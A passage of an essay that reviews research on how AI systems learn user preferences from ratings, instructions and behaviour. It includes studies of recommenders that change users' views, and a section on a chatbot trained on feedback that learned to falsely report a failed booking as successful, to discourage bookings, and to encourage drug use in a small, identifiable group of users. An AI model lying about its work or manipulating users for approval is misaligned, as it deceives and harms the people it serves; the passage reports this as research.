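| Lingered for more than 12 seconds | 0 | 0.245 | 0.948 |

When the researchers treated all actions as independent, most of the calculated probabilities were negative, and they replaced these with 0. Their next model accounted for some actions being possible only after others, such as replying after opening a notification, but most actions still counted as signs that the user did not value the notification. Every action in the table became a sign that the user valued it only when the researchers also allowed for people looking before they judged. As with Alice's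 lunches, the result depended on how the signals were related.

The anchor also has to be reliable. Milli, Belli and Hardt decided against using Twitter's "favourite" button because people also press it to save a tweet or end a conversation. "See less often" can mislead too, since someone might press it on a kind of notification they enjoy because they want fewer interruptions at work. The method also needed an estimate of how many notifications people valued, and the researchers assumed that users valued none of those that Twitter had sent at random.

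The researchers checked whether the results looked sensible, for example whether a reply counted for more than a click, but they did not compare them with users' survey answers. The results may therefore be more reliable for ranking actions by how much they indicate value than for estimating how much users valued any particular notification.

### Learning from buttons and actions together

A robot can also learn from a person's judgements and actions while they work together. Candon, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Human Preferences over a Human-Robot Collaboration*, tested this with a robot that passed ingredients to people assembling pizzas. People preferred to add ingredients in a certain order, such as cheese before sauce, or to have only a few on the table at once. The robot could learn from their actions and from two buttons they could press to approve or reject what it did.

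The researchers used the same formula as Jeon and colleagues, with separate values of β for button presses and actions. In simulations, combining both kinds of evidence reduced the error in the robot's estimate of people's preferences to 0.15, compared with 0.25 for buttons alone and 0.24 for actions alone. Using the wrong value of β for people's actions generally increased the error.

The benefit was less clear with 21 real people. The researchers estimated each person's values of β from a practice pizza, then used them for three more. The average error was 0.85 with both kinds of evidence, 1.01 with buttons alone and 0.91 with actions alone, but these differences could have been due to chance. In simulations, a robot that had learned from both kinds of evidence went against people's preferences in 36% of its actions, compared with 33% for one that had learned from people's actions alone.

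Candon and colleagues assume that a person wants the robot to follow the same preferences that guide her own actions. This was reasonable in their experiment, because participants chose a preference from a list before they started. The assumption wouldn't hold for Alice if she eats cake in moments of weakness but wants an assistant to order toast so that she doesn't have to resist the cake.

### Leaving the decision to a language model

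Many assistants have no formula for combining signals. A developer can put a user's instructions and past choices in the same prompt and let a language model decide how to use them. Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, studied this approach with choices between gambles. They asked 267 Americans to make 13 such choices and then write instructions for an AI agent that would choose for them. Participants later made 13 new choices, which the researchers compared with the agent's predictions.

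Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model from 2025, predicted 74% of the new choices from a person's past choices and 71% from the person's written instructions. Without any information about the person, it predicted 65%. Two past choices from the harder questions were enough to match the instructions. The instructions did worse largely because people struggled to describe their preferences. Instructions that Claude wrote from a person's past choices were about as useful as the choices themselves.

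This is good evidence that examples can help an assistant predict what someone will choose. But the researchers scored every prediction against the person's later choices, so the test could not show when the person's instructions were a better guide to what they would want on reflection. If someone wrote "don't let me take silly risks" and then took one, an agent that followed that instruction would have scored worse.

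Claude's predictions from choices and from instructions differed for about a quarter of the questions. When it had both kinds of information, it followed the instructions in 67% of these cases. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 did so in 49% of its own conflicting cases. Ellis and Huang suggest that the companies' training methods explain the difference, but did not test this. Newer models may behave differently, so a developer who switches models could unintentionally change how much weight an assistant gives to its users' instructions.

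Participants also chose whether an agent should use their choices or their instructions. Among those for whom one worked better, only 56% picked it, which is not clearly above chance. An assistant that asks Alice which evidence to trust will learn how she wants it to decide, but she may be wrong about which evidence predicts her choices better.

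## How the system changes the signals it learns from

An assistant that weighs Alice's lunches against her request for toast treats both as evidence of a preference she already had. That is reasonable for lunches she ate before she installed it. Once she uses it every day, the way it asks a question can change her answer, and she may order lunch partly to influence what it suggests later. After a year, its suggestions may also have changed which foods she likes.

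### What people believe when they give feedback

People judge a plan partly by what they think will happen if somebody carries it out. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment on whether people's opinion of a self-driving car affects how they want it to drive. (RLHF means reinforcement learning from human feedback.) One group first watched a simulated car obey the traffic laws and overtake safely, another watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a third watched no video. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips of legal driving. In each pair, one car saved time and the other left more room for error.

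People who had seen the crash favoured the cautious clips more than people who had seen the good driving (p = 0.015). The effect was small (Cliff's delta = 0.31). In random pairs with one person from each group, the person who had seen the crash would be the more cautious one 31 percentage points more often than the less cautious one. Neither group differed significantly from the people who saw no video. The researchers analysed 46 people per group and counted only answers that participants were extremely confident about, so less confident answers may follow a different pattern.

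It is sensible to want a clumsy car to drive slowly. In simulations by Dandekar and colleagues, an agent that sometimes moved at random near a dangerous cliff generally learned best from people who knew how unreliable it was. But a reward function fitted to people's choices about the clumsy car may include a general preference for slow driving. In that case, the car will keep driving slowly after its engineers have made it more reliable.

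People can also be wrong about the world. *Empirical Evidence and Analysis of a Critical Pitfall in Reward Learning* (Shaheen, West and Zhang, 2026) reports a randomised trial in which 211 people, most of them students, helped an elf plan a route to a cookie without falling off a cliff. The researchers told some participants that the ground was stable and others that it was slippery and sloped towards the edge. Everyone had the same goal. Nobody saw the elf walk, so they couldn't check whether the description was true.

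Participants gave feedback by choosing between two routes, dragging points on a route to correct it, and placing obstacles that forced the elf to stop and replan. The paper's estimates imply that the warning made this feedback about one standard deviation more cautious. Participants had also rated how likely the elf was to slip, and the change in these ratings accounted for 0.46 standard deviations of the effect (95% confidence interval 0.28 to 0.65). The rest may have come partly from people who took the warning as a hint about which route to recommend. This split is less certain than the total effect because the researchers randomised what people were told, not what they believed.

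The three kinds of feedback showed no significant difference in how much beliefs affected them, so a developer probably can't avoid this problem by asking for corrections instead of comparisons. Watching people walk wouldn't solve the problem either, because someone who wrongly believes the edge is slippery will keep away from it.

Learning from behaviour has an advantage, because people who act often discover their mistakes. A walker who steps near the edge and finds it firm may take the short route next time. But as Shaheen and colleagues point out, a cautious person may never take the step that would correct her. A developer who collects deliberate feedback can ask people what they expect to happen, as the researchers did, and allow for false beliefs when interpreting their answers. That seems to me the stronger advantage for an assistant, which can ask Alice whether she turned down a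 flight because she dislikes changing planes or because she thought she would miss the connection.

### How the question changes the answer

Even people who know all the facts have to interpret the question they are asked. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues studied this in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* by having participants compare short stretches of driving in a game. The game's delivery vehicle loses a point for each move, gains one for each coin and gains 50 for reaching its destination.

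Suppose one path takes three moves, picks up a coin and ends eight moves from the destination. Another takes three moves, picks up nothing and ends four moves away. The first has scored −2 and the second −3, but if there are no more coins to collect, the first can finish with at most 40 points and the second with 43. A person could reasonably prefer either path, depending on whether she is judging the points so far or the quality of the driving. If an algorithm is wrong about which she is judging, it will learn the wrong reward function.

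Researchers usually respond by looking for a more accurate observation model. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues instead tried to get people to answer the way the algorithm assumes they do. The table shows, for each method, whether people's answers matched that assumption more closely than a comparison group's did.

| What the researchers did | People per group | Judging points so far | Judging the quality of decisions |
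|---|---|---|---|
| Displayed the relevant number beside each path | 39–43 | Closer (p < 0.01) | Closer (p < 0.01) |
| Taught people to judge that way | 10 | Closer (p < 0.01) | Closer (p < 0.01) |
| Taught them in one game and tested them in another | 10 | Closer (p < 0.01) | No clear change |
| Changed only the question | 9 | Slightly closer (p < 0.05) | No significant change |

In the last row, the comparison group answered "Which path do you prefer?" The other groups answered "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" or "Which path reflects better decision-making?" The groups were small, although each person compared about 50 pairs. Most of the methods also led to better reward functions, but teaching people to judge paths by the points scored so far led to worse ones in the original game. In a version of the game that involved chance, a question meant to encourage a third way of judging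 instead moved people significantly towards judging the quality of decisions. A developer who rewords a question therefore needs to test the new wording's effect.

The researchers had taught participants the value of coins and destinations beforehand, so they could be fairly sure that they had changed how people expressed a preference and not the preference itself. If a chatbot developer asks users "Which answer taught you more?" instead of "Which answer do you prefer?" and the ratings change, the developer can't be as sure why. The new question may have helped users report what they wanted, or it may have changed what they wanted.

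Behaviour depends on presentation too, as when a cafeteria customer takes whichever dessert is at the front of the counter. But how someone behaves while rating can help a developer interpret the rating. Someone who gives two long answers the same score may find them equally good, or may have given up trying to compare them. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, argues that a weak preference can reflect difficulty comparing the options rather than indifference. In a case study of perceptual comparisons, people's response times and eye movements contained information about the size of the difference, and this information was missing from their answers.

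### Users who train the system on purpose

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite research by Treiman and colleagues, which found that people often change their answers when they know those answers will train an AI system. They sometimes override their own judgement to teach the system a norm they think it should follow. Social media users do something similar when they swipe past posts they might have enjoyed, to influence their feed.

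Shirali (2025), in *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, works out when this is worth the effort. In one example, a person opens a music app while working. She wants calm music, but she is also a fan of a singer whose songs distract her. As in the two-selves model of scrolling, her reflective self decides whether to play what the app suggests and her impulsive self decides how long she listens. She listens to the singer for longer than she listens to calm music, which earns the app more money. Many other users want to hear the singer, so the app suggests the singer first.

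Suppose calm music is worth 5 to her each time and the singer is worth 4. If she accepts the singer, the app will keep suggesting the singer, and she will get 4 every time. If she refuses, she gets nothing this time, but her refusal distinguishes her from the singer's usual listeners, so the app will suggest calm music from then on. Her reflective self gives up 4 now to gain an extra 1 each time after that.

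Whether that pays depends on how far ahead she looks. If she values each suggestion at a fraction γ of the one before, always accepting is worth 4/(1 − γ) and refusing once is worth 5γ/(1 − γ). Refusing is better when γ is more than 4/5. Shirali expresses this as a horizon, 1/(1 − γ), which is roughly the number of suggestions she takes into account. It has to be longer than

value of what she wants / (value of what she wants − value of what tempts her)

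which is 5/(5 − 4), or five suggestions. If the singer were worth only 1 to her, a horizon of 1.25 would be enough, but if the singer were worth 4.5 she would need to look ten suggestions ahead. Someone with a shorter horizon always accepts the singer, and the app never learns that she wanted anything else.

She may not have to give up anything if enough users share her taste. The app then predicts many refusals and suggests calm music from the start. The burden falls on people whose wants are unusual, or look unusual because most users are happy with the tempting option.

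Shirali also considers a button that lets her show disinterest with a little effort, such as an extra click. Pressing it is not enough, because an app that maximises only listening time would still get more of it by suggesting the singer to somebody who presses the button and then listens anyway. If she listens to the singer for twice as long as to calm music, she has to accept the singer less than half the time to make calm music the better suggestion. With the button, though, she no longer has to refuse the singer every time. Suppose pressing it reduces her payoff by 0.5. By accepting just under half the time, she gets about 2 − 0.5 = 1.5 from the first suggestion instead of nothing, and the horizon she needs falls from 5 to 3.5.

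These mathematical results assume a user who knows exactly what each kind of music is worth to her and an app that knows how every kind of user behaves. Real users have to guess how the app works. Shirali cites evidence from other researchers that people act strategically towards recommendation algorithms, but doesn't test whether they look far enough ahead.

In the model, deliberate signals have an advantage because a button lets the user steer the app while giving up less of what she enjoys. A button marked "not while I'm working" can also prevent a misunderstanding. Without it, the app might infer from her refusals that she dislikes the singer and stop suggesting the singer in the evening, when she would like to listen.

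Behaviour, however, is harder to fake. To fake a refusal, she has to give up a song she would have liked, whereas she can exaggerate a rating to push the app harder while giving up almost nothing. Exaggeration is a serious problem for a developer who wants to know how much she enjoyed the song, but less of a problem for one who wants to know what she would like the app to play. Her attempt to steer the app may express her considered wishes better than an honest report of her enjoyment would.

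### When the system changes what people want

All of this assumes that her taste in music stays the same. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) considers what happens if the system can change it. The paper replaces the single reward function with a separate one for each state of mind a person might be in, and lets the system's actions move the person between these states.

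Their main example is Bob, whose feed can show him conspiracy theories. He hates the first one and scores it −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he scores each later one +100. A system that adds up his reactions as they happen has a total of +100 by the third post, so it does best by converting him. Trying to get the highest total is enough to produce this result, even if the system has no goal of changing his mind.

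Carroll and colleagues compared eight ways to decide which of a person's judgements should count, and found problems with all of them. The table applies six of the eight to Bob.

| Whose judgement counts | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| Bob's at each moment | His later approval outweighs his first objection, so converting him pays. |
| Bob's at the end | His first objection doesn't count at all. |
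| Bob's at the start | The system holds him to views that he might have good reason to abandon. |
| Bob's as it would have developed without the system | The system can't help him improve on the views he would have reached alone. |
| That of whichever Bob the developer considers the right one | The developer has to choose, and serving that Bob may still turn him into a different one. |
| Every possible Bob's, with the system acting only if none of them would rather it did nothing | The system may never be able to do anything. |

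The example of Derek, whose greatest ambition is to be a poet, shows the difficulty of relying on early wishes. An assistant that judged everything by this ambition would push him into a poet's life, and he would then hate it.

A shorter planning horizon doesn't solve the problem. If the system plans only one post ahead, it has no incentive to convert Bob for the sake of his later approval. But it may show him clickbait, because it doesn't account for the trust he will lose.

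We could object that people often want to be changed, as when they hire a tutor. Suppose the feed shows Ben literary novels instead of conspiracy theories, and he hates the first novel but loves every later one. Ben's numbers could be exactly the same as Bob's, yet many people would think the feed had done Ben a favour. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge this and conclude that the formal description of a case may not be enough to determine which influence is acceptable.

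Their comparison gives a reason to doubt that ratings are safer than clicks. They liken feeds that learn from clicks to the first row of the table and chatbots that learn from ratings to the second, because people rate an answer after it has affected them. Bob's first objection counts against a feed that learns from clicks, but a chatbot that changed his mind within a single answer would receive only the rating he gave afterwards.

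### Learning whom to manipulate

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training a chatbot on users' approval could teach it to manipulate them. The experiment started with Llama 3 8B, a small model that its developer had already trained to behave safely. Other language models played the users and gave its answers a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The researchers trained the chatbot to favour answers that earned approval, collected new feedback and repeated the process.

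Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. In one task the chatbot tried to book a ticket but got an error that the user couldn't see. Users gave poor ratings when it admitted the problem, so it learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. When the researchers used another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data, the lying stopped, but the chatbot started discouraging people from booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in such weather.

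The researchers then set up therapy-like conversations in which only 2% of users rewarded the chatbot for encouraging habits such as drug use. Those users' background descriptions contained clues that identified them. The chatbot learned to encourage them and to give everyone else appropriate advice. This is ordinary personalisation, since each group got the answers it rated highly. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language often showed no change. Adding examples of safe behaviour to the training data did little to prevent the harm, even when they made up to three-quarters of the data.

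All the users in the experiment were simulated, and the researchers designed some of them to reward bad advice. They admit that parts of the set-up were unrealistic. The experiment therefore doesn't measure how often real users would reward bad advice, but it does show that a chatbot can learn from such users even if they are uncommon. Williams and colleagues note that paid raters are safer in one respect, because a chatbot usually has no information about the person who will judge its answer and so can't target them. This protection is missing when a thumbs-up comes from a user whose history the chatbot can read, even if the user gives it deliberately.

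### Liking and wanting over four weeks

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a later trial of how an AI system's behaviour affects what real people want from it. The researchers assigned 2,028 British adults to talk to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They made five versions of the chatbot, from cold and formal to warm and relationship-seeking, by adding a fixed pattern to the model's internal activity at different strengths. The warmer versions joked, claimed to have feelings and talked about themselves.

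The trial relied on psychologists' distinction between liking an experience and wanting more of it. The two usually go together, but in addiction people can want something more and more while enjoying it less. After every conversation, participants rated how engaging and likeable the chatbot was. Each week they reported how sad they felt when conversations ended, which the researchers used to measure wanting.

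In the first session, participants rated the relationship-seeking chatbots 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale than the relationship-avoiding ones. By the twentieth session the difference was 4 points, because people had tired of the relationship-seeking chatbots and grown to like the relationship-avoiding ones. But sadness at parting rose in every group, and it rose faster with the relationship-seeking chatbots, although much of the increase came in the last week, when participants were about to lose access. People who had used those chatbots also ended the month about 6 points more interested in AI companionship. A separate group who had only one conversation showed no such effect a month later.

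For 23% of participants, wanting rose while liking fell. Some people would probably show this pattern by chance with any chatbot, so the comparison between versions is more informative. Kirk and colleagues estimate that for every 23 people who used a relationship-seeking chatbot instead of a relationship-avoiding one, one more person developed the pattern. The relationship-seeking versions had no detectable effect on emotional or social health over the month.

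A behavioural test gave less clear results. At the end, participants could spend extra time saying goodbye to the chatbot, and 44% did. Averaged across the versions, they were about as likely to do so after a relationship-avoiding chatbot as after a relationship-seeking one. Some may have said goodbye only out of politeness. People who said goodbye to the coldest version were the most likely to feel worse afterwards.

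The researchers set the chatbots' personalities themselves, so the trial doesn't show that a chatbot would learn to create attachment. But it does show that a developer who trained on first impressions would reward relationship-seeking behaviour. Kirk and colleagues conclude that the short-term ratings developers typically use overestimate how much people will like this behaviour in the long run.

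Behaviour might have misled the developer for longer. People who want to come back presumably do, even if they enjoy each conversation less than the last. Return visits can reveal that a feed wastes people's time, but here they could make a chatbot look better while its users were tiring of it. The trial didn't measure this directly, because the researchers scheduled the conversations.

The developer could have discovered the problem by continuing to ask for ratings, since the falling scores came from the participants themselves. Asking only "Was this helpful?" would have helped even on the first day. Participants rated the relationship-seeking chatbots no more helpful than the others (a difference of 0.2 points), and this hardly changed over the month, so the developer would have had no reason to make the chatbot warmer. However, someone who came to the chatbot for company might reasonably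 think helpfulness was the wrong thing to ask about.
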